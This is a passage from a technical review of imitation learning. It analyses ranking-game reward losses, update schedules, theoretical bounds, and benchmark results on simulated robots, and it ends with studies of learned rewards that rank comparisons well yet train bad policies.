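Chirra and colleagues reached a similar shape by trial and error. They had a language model propose 200 formulas for turning ℓ into a reward, trained a policy with each on a simplified version of Space Invaders, and kept the formulas whose policies ended up closest to the expert. The winner was

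½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1)

where sigmoid(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). Multiplied by 10, it gives 8.58, 2.5 and 0.03 in the three states, which is closer to the squared reward than to R*. The plain sigmoid is exactly R*/k, and in a comparison of three bounded curves on the same game it did worst. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to states with ℓ near −1.8, which they associate with almost random behaviour. There, the sigmoid still pays 0.14, while their formula pays 0.004.

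The new formula outperformed GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and a fourth formula on games that the search had not used. It also outperformed them on simulated robots by most measures, though its median was slightly below AIRL's. This fits the view that bounded rewards help, but the new formula also differs from its rivals in shape. The result on the plain sigmoid is weaker evidence against L_k, because it comes from only the game on which the search had selected the winner, and because the rewards came from a logistic classifier instead of a regression.

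### How close the policy gets to the expert

Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound on the imitation gap at an approximate equilibrium. It involves two errors. The sampling error ε_r measures how far the loss on a finite dataset can be from the true loss, and the policy error ε_π is how much return the policy still gives up under the learned reward. With R_max for the largest learned reward and R_E for the largest ground-truth reward, the bound in their appendix is

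imitation gap ≤ (4·R_E / (1 − γ)) · √( ((1 − γ)·ε_π + 4·R_max·√(2ε_r)) / k )

(The main text has √ε_r where the appendix has √(2ε_r).) The proof has four steps.

1. With high probability, the loss on the samples is within 2·R_max²·ε_r of the true loss, whatever the reward. The reward that fits the samples best therefore has a true loss at most 4·R_max²·ε_r above that of R*.
2. Since the loss is quadratic, a reward with nearly the lowest loss must be close to R* wherever the expert or the agent spends time. Its average under either of them differs from the average of R* by at most R_max·√(8ε_r).
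3. No policy beats the agent by more than ε_π under the learned reward, and this includes the expert's. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this difference in returns into a difference in averages. Replacing the learned reward with R* adds the error from step 2 twice, once for each average. Under R*, the difference in averages is k times the divergence, so the divergence is at most the expression under the large square root.
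4. A small divergence means that expert and agent divide their time similarly. The absolute differences between their visits add up to at most twice the square root of the divergence. Multiplying by the largest ground-truth reward and dividing by 1 − γ gives a limit on the imitation gap.

The same argument works for demonstrations without actions if the ground-truth reward depends only on the state. We can also see from this argument why the equilibrium is desirable, since with no errors the divergence is zero and the agent matches the expert.

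The bound is very weak with realistic errors. Suppose γ = 0.99 and R_E = 1, so that no return can exceed 100. Let k and R_max be 10, the sampling error 0.0001 and the policy error 1. The policy error contributes 0.01 to the numerator, and the sampling error contributes 40·√0.0002, or 0.566. Dividing the total by 10 gives 0.0576, whose square root is 0.24. Multiplying by 4/0.01 gives 96. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the agent's return is within 96 of the expert's, when the largest possible difference is 100.

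The bound is this large partly because the proof is careless with constants. Step 4 mixes two definitions of the distance between distributions, one of which is twice the other. Using a single definition and the fact that rewards here can't be negative reduces the leading 4 to 1 and the bound to 24. Step 2 omits a factor of 2 from the second derivative of the loss. Restoring it replaces √(2ε_r) with √ε_r, as in the main text, and lowers the bound to about 20.

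The larger obstacle is the amount of data. Sikchi and colleagues suggest bounding the sampling error with standard tools such as Hoeffding's inequality. For a single fixed reward function, an error of 0.0001 at 95 percent confidence would take about 180 million independent samples of the expert's behaviour. Even if the 1,000 steps of one recording counted as independent samples, the error would be about 0.04. The printed bound would then limit the divergence to 1.17, but the divergence can never exceed 1 anyway. Even with both corrections, the theorem would guarantee only a gap of at most about 91 out of 100. It therefore cannot explain why rank-game comes close to the expert after training on a single recording. The neural network presumably generalises far better than this kind of worst-case bound guarantees.

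### What extra comparisons do to the margin

The theorem covers a dataset with only the expert-agent comparison. Suppose the dataset also contains behaviours ρ₁ to ρₙ, ranked between the agent and the expert, with targets k₁ to kₙ between 0 and k. The best reward in each state is then the average of all the targets, weighted by visits:

R* = (k·ρᴱ + Σ kᵢ·ρᵢ) / (ρᴱ + ρ^π + Σ ρᵢ)

Adding the behaviour (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to the three-state example, with a target of 5, changes the rewards to 8.33, 5 and 1.67. The expert, the new behaviour and the agent then average 7, 5 and 3, which is the correct order, but the gap between expert and agent shrinks from 4.5 to 4.

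To describe this change, Sikchi and colleagues define an effective margin, k_eff. It is the k that would produce the same reward in a given state if the dataset contained only the expert-agent comparison:

k_eff = R* · (ρᴱ + ρ^π) / ρᴱ

Dropping the terms kᵢ·ρᵢ from R*, which can't be negative, gives a lower bound:

k_eff ≥ k / (1 + Σ ρᵢ / (ρᴱ + ρ^π))

The version printed in the paper omits the denominator (ρᴱ + ρ^π), which makes the guaranteed margin look too large. For state B, the printed formula gives a margin of at least 10/(1 + 0.8) = 5.56. If the added behaviour's target is close to 0, the reward in B is about 2/1.2 = 1.67 and the effective margin is 3.33, the minimum the corrected formula allows. The margin shrinks most in states where the added behaviours spend much more time than the expert and the agent do. It can also rise, as in state C, where it is 13.3 with the target of 5.

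A smaller margin loosens the bound on the imitation gap. Sikchi and colleagues hypothesise that informative comparisons compensate by making the policy easier to train, and they report no loss of final performance in their experiments.

However, extra comparisons can also change the game's equilibrium. Suppose the agent already matches the expert. With a target of 5 for the added behaviour, the reward is still 5 in all three states, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. With a target of 8, the rewards are 5.2, 7 and 6, and the agent does better by spending more time in B than the expert does. So preferences do not always leave the expert's behaviour optimal, although Sikchi and colleagues assume they do when explaining why rank-game tolerates noisy labels.

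The boat race shows that the shift can help or hurt. With L_k and equal weight on the expert-agent comparison and the ranking of the two poor boats, the game settles with the policy spending 51 percent of its time on the course and 49 percent in the lagoon. At that point both places have the same learned reward, and the policy averages a true reward of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for the expert and 0.60 under the supremum loss. This gain depends on the lagoon being worth 0.5. If it were worth only 0.05, the judge would still rank the two boats the same way and the policy would not change, but it would average 0.54, well below the expert's 0.71.

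Also ranking the expert above the better of the two boats, as Sikchi and colleagues do with their offline recordings, moves the policy to 97 percent on the course, and the policy averages over 0.97 whichever value the lagoon has. The expert's visits now count as the better behaviour in two comparisons, while the boat that favours the lagoon counts as better in one and worse in the other, so the learned reward no longer gives extra credit for its lagoon visits. The extra comparison needs no new data, so it makes sense to include it.

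### When the learned order is wrong

With a single comparison, the learned reward always gives the better behaviour a higher average, since the gap is k times a divergence, which is never negative. This guarantee does not hold with several comparisons, because L_k assigns a target to each state that a behaviour visits, whereas the judge ranked whole behaviours.

Suppose the agent spends half its time in state A and half in C, a second behaviour spends half in B and half in C, and the expert stays in A. A judge whose true rewards are 0.8 in A, 1 in B and 0 in C ranks the agent worst, the second behaviour next and the expert best, with averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. With targets of 0, 5 and 10 for the three behaviours, the loss is lowest when the rewards are 6.67 in A, 5 in B and 2.5 in C. The agent then averages 4.58 and the second behaviour only 3.75, which reverses the judge's ranking of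 the two. This happens because the expert's high target raises the reward in A, which the agent also visits, but not the reward in B. The loss is at fault, since other rewards, including the true one, satisfy every comparison.

Sikchi and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen. They drew random visitation distributions and increasing targets, computed the reward that minimises the loss, and counted the share of comparisons it satisfied. With many states, the order was almost always right, but accuracy fell as the number of ranked behaviours increased. The random distributions probably make this test too easy. In a large state space, they resemble one another about equally, so each behaviour's position in the ranking depends on its own target. Real behaviours overlap unevenly. For example, a beginner and an expert start a race at the same place, and a failed attempt to open a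 door may include most of a successful one.

One alternative is to regress the average reward of each behaviour towards its target, instead of the reward in each state. Sikchi and colleagues call this the ideal loss, and show that the state-by-state loss is an upper bound on it, so a small state-by-state loss guarantees a small ideal loss. But with the ideal loss, the network must learn which states made a trajectory good, a problem known as credit assignment. The state-by-state loss avoids this by giving every state in a trajectory the same target. For the offline rankings, Sikchi and colleagues use a compromise that also fits the total reward over ten-step snippets.

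*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses whole trajectories that a person has sorted into rating classes. It draws one trajectory from each class, sums the discounted learned rewards along each, and ranks the resulting returns with a differentiable sorting procedure. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the human ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the learned ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. In the example above, this loss would penalise the reversed order directly, which L_k does not. However, it sets no target for the reward in any single state, so it lacks L_k's direct control over the reward's range. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same advantage and drawback but uses pairs.

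L_k also does not recover magnitudes that the judge never supplied, although Sikchi and colleagues write on their project page that with unlimited preferences it can recover the expert's exact reward. Suppose a judge compares staying in A, staying in B and staying in C, and always prefers A to B and B to C. If each pair is equally common, L_k assigns k to A, k/2 to B and 0 to C, no matter how many times the judge repeats these answers or whether B is really worth 0.9 or 0.1. The middle value reflects how often B won, so a different mix of comparisons would change it.

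### Choosing k

The theorem's bound is tightest when R_max equals k, but once they are equal, it gives no reason to prefer one value of k to another. Although k is in the denominator, doubling k and R_max together also doubles every learned reward, so an equally good policy gives up twice as much return. The policy error therefore doubles too, and the factors of 2 cancel.

In practice k matters a great deal. Sikchi and colleagues set R_max equal to k, tried different values, and found that intermediate ones worked best, with 10 the best. They attribute this to two difficulties in training neural networks. Large rewards make the optimisation landscape less smooth, while small ones leave so little difference between the values of good and bad actions that estimation errors can reverse their order. A third reason may be that soft actor-critic, the algorithm that trains the policy, adds a bonus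 for unpredictable actions. Unless the weight of this bonus adapts, k also determines how much the learned reward counts relative to the bonus, so the best k may differ for other algorithms.

The spacing of the targets between 0 and k matters less. For interpolated trajectories, Sikchi and colleagues tried targets that rise in equal steps and targets that rise faster near the agent's end. With k = 10 and five mixtures, the target for the mixture closest to the agent is 1.67 with equal steps and 2.43 with their preferred curve. Up to a point, a steeper rise near the agent sped up learning, perhaps because the agent mostly has to choose between behaviours close to its own.

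Setting k = 10 worked across all their tasks, but they list the need to set such values by hand as a limitation. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, use one target for expert data and another for agent data, and during training they move each towards the average reward that its data currently receives. They prove that the learned rewards converge to values between the two targets, so the rewards stay bounded without a fixed k. On four simulated robots, RIZE outperformed SQIL and LS-IQ, which both use fixed targets, and it was the only method tested that reached expert performance on the humanoid. RIZE also learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, so these comparisons do not show how much of the gain came from the moving targets.

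## Alternating the updates of the two players

The reward that best fits the comparisons depends on how the current policy behaves, and the best policy depends on the current reward, so a designer has to decide how far to update one before updating the other. Chirra and colleagues note that researchers often consider adversarial imitation unstable, like the generative adversarial networks that inspired it.

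### Why simultaneous steps can fail

Suppose a boat has only one thing to learn, which is how much time to spend on the race course. Write x for the expert's share of time on the course minus the boat's share, and y for the reward for being there, with no reward anywhere else. The gap between expert and boat is then xy. The policy player makes the gap smaller by changing x, while a reward player with the supremum loss makes it larger by changing y:

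min over x, max over y of xy

At the equilibrium, x and y are both 0, so the boat matches the expert and the reward no longer separates them. Now let both players take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same moment. The policy player moves x to x − 0.1y, and the reward player moves y to y + 0.1x. The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01·(x² + y²)

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5 percent, at every step. After 1,000 steps it would be about 145 times as large, unless limits on x and y stopped it.

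The players circle the equilibrium as they drift away from it. While the boat spends less time on the course than the expert does, the reward for the course rises and the boat spends more time there. By the time it matches the expert, the reward is high, so the boat overshoots. The reward then falls below zero and drives the boat off the course again. Smaller steps only slow the drift. With a step of 0.01, the distance grows by 3 percent per circuit instead of 37 percent, but a circuit takes ten times as many steps. If the players take turns, so that the reward player responds to the policy's latest move, they circle indefinitely, getting no closer to the equilibrium but no longer drifting away.

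One way to stop the circling is to let the reward player respond fully before the policy moves. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the best response is 1 when the boat is behind the expert and −1 when it is ahead. The policy player then moves x towards 0 in steps of 0.1 and eventually oscillates within 0.1 of it. Another way is to subtract a penalty of y²/2 from the reward player's objective, much as L_k adds a penalty to the supremum loss. Even simultaneous steps then bring the players closer to the equilibrium, by about 4.6 percent a step in the long run. Because a better schedule and a better loss can each stop the circling, only experiments can show how much each contributes in practice.

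### Leaders and followers

Letting one player respond fully turns the problem into a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. Write a and b for the players' parameters and L_A and L_B for their losses. The leader solves

minimise L_A(a, b\*(a)), where b\*(a) is the b that minimises L_B(a, b)

The leader's gradient has two parts:

dL_A/da = ∂L_A/∂a + (db\*/da) · ∂L_A/∂b

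The term ∂L_A/∂a is the effect of the leader's move if the follower does not change. The remaining term is the effect through the follower's response, and it takes a lot of computation when the follower is a neural network. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) dropped this term in their work on reinforcement learning with a learned model of the environment, and Sikchi and colleagues do the same. With this first-order approximation, the algorithm trains the follower nearly to convergence and then updates the leader with a few ordinary gradient steps. According to Sikchi and colleagues, Rajeswaran and colleagues found this more stable than simultaneous gradient steps. Other researchers have proved that Stackelberg methods converge when the players' losses are smooth.

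The omitted term is zero in a zero-sum game such as GAIL. There the follower has already made the leader's loss as large as possible, so a small change in b has no first-order effect on it. The ranking game is general-sum, so the omission changes the policy's update. With L_k and the policy as leader, the reward in each state is R\* = k·ρᴱ/(ρᴱ + ρ^π), and the policy's average reward works out as

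E_ρ^π[R\*] = k·(1 − D)/2

where D is the divergence between the expert's visits and the policy's. A leader that anticipates the reward's response therefore does best by matching the expert exactly. The full gradient would in effect maximise the square of R\*, which pays less for mediocre states, whereas the first-order approximation maximises R\* itself.

With the reward as leader, the exact game has a degenerate solution. The reward player must minimise its loss, L_k, against a policy that fully maximises the chosen reward. That policy could copy the expert, so its average reward is at least the expert's average, m. The loss is then at least m² + (k − m)², which is smallest when m = k/2. A constant reward of k/2 reaches this minimum but gives the policy nothing to learn. The practical algorithm departs from the exact game by comparing the expert with every past policy, so a constant reward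 no longer minimises the loss as long as the data contain worse behaviour than the expert's.

### The two schedules

With the policy as leader, a round of rank-game goes as follows.

1. Run the policy in the environment, store what happens in a replay buffer, and update the policy with soft actor-critic. This takes about 1,000 updates on the locomotion tasks, and the algorithm recomputes the rewards of stored transitions with the current reward function.
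2. Collect the trajectories from this round, extend any that ended early to full length, and discard the reward player's data from earlier rounds.
3. Add interpolated comparisons, if the designer wants them.
4. Train the reward function until its loss on a held-out tenth of the data stops improving.

When the reward is the leader, step 2 adds the new trajectories to those from all earlier rounds, so trajectories from every past policy stay in D, ranked below the expert's. Each new round makes up a smaller share of the data, about a tenth in round 10 and a thousandth in round 1,000, so the reward changes more and more slowly.

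In the three-state example with k = 10, suppose the agent's visits stay at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for nine rounds, then match the expert's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in round 10. With the policy as leader, the new reward is 5 in every state. With the reward as leader, the pooled visits are (0.16, 0.2, 0.64), so the rewards are 8.1, 5 and 1.4. The agent still gains by spending more time in A, even though it already spends as much time there as the expert, so it can overshoot for a while. However, the reward won't change abruptly.

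If the reward leads, the policy should in principle train nearly to convergence in each round. But soft actor-critic works poorly with many updates per environment step, so more updates would require more interaction under a fixed reward. Sikchi and colleagues tried this and found that it slowed learning. They settled on the same number of policy updates and the same stopping rule for reward training in the policy-led and reward-led schedules, so in practice the two differ only in the data used to train the reward. The policy-led schedule resembles GAIL, which trains its discriminator on the current policy. The reward-led schedule resembles Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, which kept a list of all earlier policies, and discriminator-actor-critic (DAC), which trains a discriminator on the whole replay buffer.

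### Settings that mattered

Stopping on the held-out loss worked better than fixing the number of reward updates by hand, but it was slow. Sikchi and colleagues also tried setting the number of updates to the dataset size divided by the batch size of 1,024, which worked equally well. With the policy as leader and 1,000 steps per round, that rule gives about one update per round, the same as GAIL. Interpolated trajectories may raise the number somewhat. The reward network also keeps its weights between rounds, so it may need little retraining when the policy has barely changed. Even so, if so few updates worked as well, it is hard to argue that refitting the reward nearly to convergence was essential.

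Sikchi and colleagues could run only a few policy updates because rank-game's agent has to train in the environment itself. Rajeswaran and colleagues could run more because their agent trained inside a learned model. Sikchi and colleagues also kept the reward simple, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, penalising large weights and clipping the output to between −10 and 10. The same values worked across all their tasks, and they left the settings of soft actor-critic unchanged.

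### A changed goal and a heavier robot

To compare the schedules, Sikchi and colleagues changed the task 100,000 steps into training Hopper, the one-legged robot. In one test they replaced the demonstrations with ones of the robot hopping backwards, and in the other they multiplied the robot's mass by 1.2. Both changes caused a sudden drop in performance.

The policy-led schedule adapted faster to the new goal. Its reward player had discarded the old data, so it could refit at once to the difference between the backward-hopping expert and the current policy. With the reward as leader, half of the agent's data would still predate the change after another 100,000 steps. Sikchi and colleagues attribute the reward-led schedule's delay to having to unlearn the comparisons from the agent's history. How much it had to unlearn depends on whether those comparisons still included the forward-hopping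 expert, which they do not specify. If they did, they contradicted the new demonstrations. If the new expert replaced the old one throughout, the comparisons correctly ranked forward hopping below backward hopping, and the reward was just slow to adjust.

The reward-led schedule adapted faster to the heavier robot. The goal had not changed and the reward depended only on the robot's state, so what the reward player had learned from earlier behaviour still applied. It had compared the expert with the clumsy movements of early training, and a robot that suddenly gains weight may stumble in similar ways. The policy-led reward reflects only recent behaviour. It is also nearly flat once the policy is close to the expert, so it gives little guidance to a robot that has just lost its balance.

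A plausible rule from these tests is to discard old data if the goal may change and keep it if the environment may change. But the tests cover only one robot and one change of each kind.

### Learning to move from one recording

The main experiment used six simulated locomotion tasks whose goals and dynamics stayed fixed. They range from Swimmer, with 8 state dimensions and 2 action dimensions, to Humanoid, with 376 and 17. Each method received a single expert trajectory without actions and 2 million environment steps. Sikchi and colleagues ran each method five times and measured each run by its average return over ten trajectories. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to the expert.

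"A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning" compares rank-game with several methods that learn from observation. BCO infers the expert's actions and clones them. GAIfO trains a discriminator on the current policy's state transitions, and DACfO adapts DAC to demonstrations without actions. f-IRL learns a reward that brings the agent's visits to each state closer to the expert's. OPOLO matches transitions using data from earlier policies and a model that infers actions. The paper also tests IQ-Learn, which learns a value function without a separate reward player, but omits it from the results table because it performed so poorly.

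A control experiment tests the loss more directly. It keeps rank-game's code, batch sizes, clipping and update schedules but replaces L_k with the supremum loss. The table gives mean scores with standard deviations across runs and omits Swimmer, where every method scored between 95 and 106.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCO | 20.1 ± 2.2 | 5.1 ± 3.8 | 4.0 ± 1.3 | 12.8 ± 1.3 | 3.9 ± 1.2 |
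| GAIfO | 81.1 ± 10.0 | 13.5 ± 7.2 | 83.8 ± 2.6 | 20.1 ± 24.4 | 3.9 ± 1.8 |
| DACfO | 94.7 ± 3.6 | 85.0 ± 5.1 | 54.7 ± 44.6 | 86.5 ± 1.7 | 19.3 ± 32.2 |
| f-IRL | 97.5 ± 0.6 | 96.1 ± 4.6 | 101.2 ± 1.3 | 71.2 ± 19.8 | 77.9 ± 6.4 |
| OPOLO | 89.6 ± 5.5 | 88.9 ± 3.2 | 79.2 ± 24.4 | 93.4 ± 3.8 | 24.9 ± 17.0 |
| Control, policy as leader | 86.5 ± 7.7 | 90.7 ± 15.2 | 75.6 ± 1.9 | 82.4 ± 9.1 | 94.5 ± 3.2 |
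| Control, reward as leader | 92.3 ± 8.6 | 96.8 ± 2.5 | 94.4 ± 2.9 | 78.1 ± 4.2 | 91.3 ± 9.3 |
| Rank-game, policy as leader | 87.1 ± 16.1 | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 98.9 ± 1.8 | 96.8 ± 3.3 |
| Rank-game, reward as leader | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 101.1 ± 7.5 | 93.2 ± 1.3 | 93.2 ± 3.0 | 94.5 ± 4.1 |

Rank-game is the only method that scored above 87 on every task, and it did so with both schedules. Its lead was largest on Humanoid, but f-IRL scored highest on Walker. Neither schedule was better overall. Scores were higher on Hopper and HalfCheetah when the reward led, and on Ant and Humanoid when the policy led.

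The spread of scores also shows how unstable some of the earlier methods were. DACfO averaged 19.3 on Humanoid with a standard deviation of 32.2, which would fit one successful run and four failures. Its results on Walker varied even more. A designer who trained DACfO only once could easily conclude either that it works well or that it doesn't work at all.

### How much credit does the loss deserve?

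On Humanoid, GAIfO scored 3.9, the policy-led control 94.5 and policy-led rank-game 96.8. The control, which uses the supremum loss, therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement, and the remaining 2.3 points are within the variation between runs. On Ant, the corresponding scores were 20.1, 82.4 and 98.9. Replacing the supremum loss added 16.5 points there, too many to attribute to chance, and added 15.1 when the reward was the leader.

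Averages over the five tasks in the table show a similar pattern. GAIfO averages 40.5, the policy-led control 85.9 and policy-led rank-game 94.2, so the control gains 45 points over GAIfO and rank-game adds another 8. DACfO, which also keeps old data, averages 68.0, the reward-led control 90.6 and reward-led rank-game 96.3, which are gains of 23 and then 6 points.

Moving to the control changes much more than the schedule. Sikchi and colleagues ran GAIfO and DACfO with other researchers' code and settings. GAIfO also learns only from fresh data, while the control's policy reuses old transitions, so GAIfO may have needed more than 2 million steps. The original GAIL matched the expert on a simulated humanoid in Ho and Ermon's experiments, although it had the expert's actions. DACfO is a fairer comparison because it already reuses old data and extends episodes that end early. The 23-point gap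 between DACfO and its control is therefore a better estimate of the combined effect of schedule and implementation, but these results can't separate the two.

The benefit of the ranking loss is clearer in the learning curves than in the final scores. The controls learned about as fast as OPOLO, the strongest earlier method, whereas rank-game learned considerably faster. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that fitting rewards to fixed targets is an easier optimisation problem than maximising a gap. Summarising the ablations, they attribute most of the improvement to the ranking loss, the limited reward range and the frequency of updates. Faster learning matters on a physical robot, where every step takes time and can cause damage. But if the designer can run 2 million steps, much of the benefit comes from careful implementation, which also helps the older loss.

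Nobody ran L_k inside GAIfO's or DACfO's original code, so we don't know whether the new loss could have stabilised those methods without the other changes. It might have, since a penalty on the reward stops the circling in the xy game even when both players move at once.

### Searching for a more stable reward

Chirra and colleagues (2025) kept the update schedule and searched for a better formula to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. They started from four existing formulas, including GAIL's. In each generation, GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The search took three hours on a simplified Space Invaders. Compared with GAIL, the best formula reduced the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's by 20 percent and raised normalised returns by 12.5 percent. A second search produced formulas whose curves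 had nearly the same shape.

Chirra and colleagues measured stability partly by how random the agent's actions remained. On HalfCheetah, randomness fell almost as low for agents trained with the new formula, DAIL, as for agents trained on the true reward. It stayed higher for GAIL's agents, which they attribute to a noisier reward.

However, the advantage depends on how one regularises the discriminator (keeps it from fitting its data too sharply). The table shows average scores on three simplified Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the expert.

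| Regulariser | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL won with three of the five settings. The main experiments used a gradient penalty, which suits DAIL better than GAIL on these games. GAIL without a regulariser did as well as DAIL with the gradient penalty. DAIL still has the higher best score and the higher worst score, so the evidence favours it, but a poor choice of regulariser can lower GAIL's score more than using the older formula does. DAIL also lacks a convergence guarantee. Its formula stays the same throughout training, and Chirra and colleagues suggest that formulas which adapt to the stage of training might do better.

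### Pretraining the policy and the reward

Adversarial imitation needs a lot of interaction. Experiments have repeatedly found that starting from a cloned policy instead of a random one hardly helps, because the policy gets worse as soon as adversarial training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the reward player, which still starts from random weights and so changes a good policy in arbitrary ways.

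Their bound on the imitation gap contains a policy error, which cloning reduces, and a reward error, which it leaves in place. Write G(r) for the gap in return between the expert and the initial policy under a reward r. After K rounds, the reward error is

( G(true reward) − G(initial reward) ) / K

A good initial reward therefore only has to measure the gap between the expert and the initial policy correctly, even if it differs from the true reward. Any potential-based shaping of the true reward would work, because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

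Xu and colleagues get such a reward from the cloned policy. They assume that the expert is Boltzmann-rational. The logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s is then

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + expected V(next state)

where V is the expert's expected future return, including the bonus for unpredictable actions. The right-hand side is the true reward plus a shaping term. For an expert who chooses between two actions 73 percent to 27, these rewards are −0.31 and −1.31. Cloning estimates these probabilities, so one round of supervised learning supplies both the initial policy and the initial reward. The method, called CoPT-AIL, then continues with ordinary adversarial imitation.

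Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated control tasks, with three runs per method. It learned at least as fast as the earlier adversarial methods on every task. On four of them, including two with a hopping robot, it came close to the expert's performance with much less interaction. Pretraining only the policy was about as slow as no pretraining, and it was unstable on two tasks. The difference between this ablation and the full method is the best evidence that the initial reward matters.

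The theory supports this explanation less strongly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a task lasts H steps, a random initial reward adds at most 2H/K to the bound after K rounds. Having only N demonstrations adds an error of at least H·√(|S||A|/N), where |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs, and more rounds don't reduce it. With 1,000 such pairs and 10 rounds, the error from the initial reward can be the larger of the two only if there are more than 25,000 demonstrations. The guarantee for CoPT-AIL also contains a factor C, the largest ratio between the cloned policy's visits to a state and the expert's, which can be very large if the clone reaches states that the expert hardly ever enters.

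A simpler fix may be to run the cloned policy once and fit the reward before the first policy update. In the algorithm that Xu and colleagues analyse, the random reward affects only that update, because the reward player then solves its problem exactly. The fitted reward maximises the gap between expert and clone, so it can't understate that gap by more than the sampling error, and the reward error in the bound nearly disappears. This is also the order in a policy-led schedule. Fitting the reward first would also work without the expert's actions, which CoPT-AIL needs for cloning. With neural networks the fit is only approximate, so it would take an experiment to show whether this works as well.

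### Imitation without an opposing player

The most direct way to avoid circling is to remove the opposition between the players. SQIL does this by fixing the rewards in advance, while IQ-Learn and a related method, ValueDICE, avoid the alternation by learning values directly. Chirra and colleagues consider the evidence for ValueDICE and IQ-Learn mixed because adversarial methods have often matched or beaten them. They also note that the two methods adapt less easily to demonstrations without actions. IQ-Learn failed with such demonstrations in the locomotion experiment.

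Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, propose a method for exactly that setting, called UfO. It trains a policy together with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The two take turns:

1. For each state in the expert's recording, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts where it leads. Training changes the policy so that the prediction moves closer to the expert's actual next state.
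2. The agent then acts in the environment, and training corrects the model's predictions for the transitions that the agent experiences.

These players also depend on each other, but their goals don't conflict. A more accurate model helps the policy, and a better policy takes the agent to states where the model needs to be accurate. The policy also learns how to change its action to get closer to the expert's next state, whereas a reward would only score the action it tried. Any action that leads to the right state is acceptable, so UfO does not require each transition to have only one possible action. However, the model may be wrong about states the agent has not reached yet, and the policy can then learn an action that works only in the model. The next round of experience can correct the error if the agent reaches those states.

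UfO uses adversarial training only briefly, after its main stage. Gavenski and colleagues freeze the model and train the policy against a discriminator for ten epochs, with a much lower learning rate and limits on the size of each update. They keep this stage short because longer adversarial training could overwrite what the policy has learned. They report that UfO outperformed the expert and the competing methods in five environments, and that its results varied less than those of the other methods. It already outperformed the other methods without the adversarial stage, which improved the results only slightly. UfO's losses do not reward improving on the expert, so it may score higher than the expert because it acts more consistently.

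This is a reasonable case for omitting the reward player when a designer has only good recordings. But UfO cannot use a comparison between two failed attempts, because it does not assign a value to behaviour. In the door and pen tasks, rank-game succeeded only after it received ranked trajectories of mixed quality, and UfO could not have learned from their ranking.

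## How the learned reward fails and how to test for it

A ranking game produces a reward as well as a policy, and a designer could reuse the reward to train a different robot, or the same robot with a better learning algorithm. The reward can fail in two ways. It may predict a judge's comparisons almost perfectly and still produce bad behaviour when a policy maximises it, which is called reward misidentification. It may also produce good behaviour in the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new policy to do the same task. Researchers detect this second failure with a relearning test, in which they freeze the reward and train a new policy on it from scratch.

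### High accuracy and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested how policies behave when their reward is learned under favorable conditions. Its tasks included Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target, and two in which a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, then generated trajectories of varying quality by replacing between 0 and 100 percent of the expert's actions with random ones, as D-REX does. The largest dataset contained 324 trajectories, and ranking every pair by true reward gave 52,326 comparisons without errors. The reward network's inputs included everything needed to compute the true reward. Tien and colleagues fitted the network with the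 Bradley-Terry loss, froze it, and trained a policy on it for a million steps.

The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Return under the learned reward | Return under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 vs 3.4 | −42.7 vs −5.6 | 0.10 vs 0.83 |
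| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 vs 124.0 | −27.4 vs 128.9 | 0.60 vs 0.99 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 vs 10.3 | −47.2 vs 248.4 | 0.01 vs 0.97 |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one. So policy training had worked as intended, and the failure came from the reward.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the 60 new trajectories behind them also came from noisy versions of the expert. If the six noise levels contributed equally, about 85 percent of the test pairs contrast different amounts of noise, and a reward could rank most of those pairs correctly by detecting how erratic the movements are. The test doesn't cover the kind of behaviour the policies ended up producing, which neither the expert nor its noisy copies produce.

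More data of the same kind helped only with feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.60 with 52,326. The success rate for itch scratching stayed near zero. On Reacher, it rose from 0.04 to 0.10, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

The result was different for HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward again performed badly, but its return under that reward was only 191, compared with 816 for the good policy. So the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, and the policy learner failed to maximise it. Tien and colleagues attribute this exception to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

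### A wrong sign and a spinning arm

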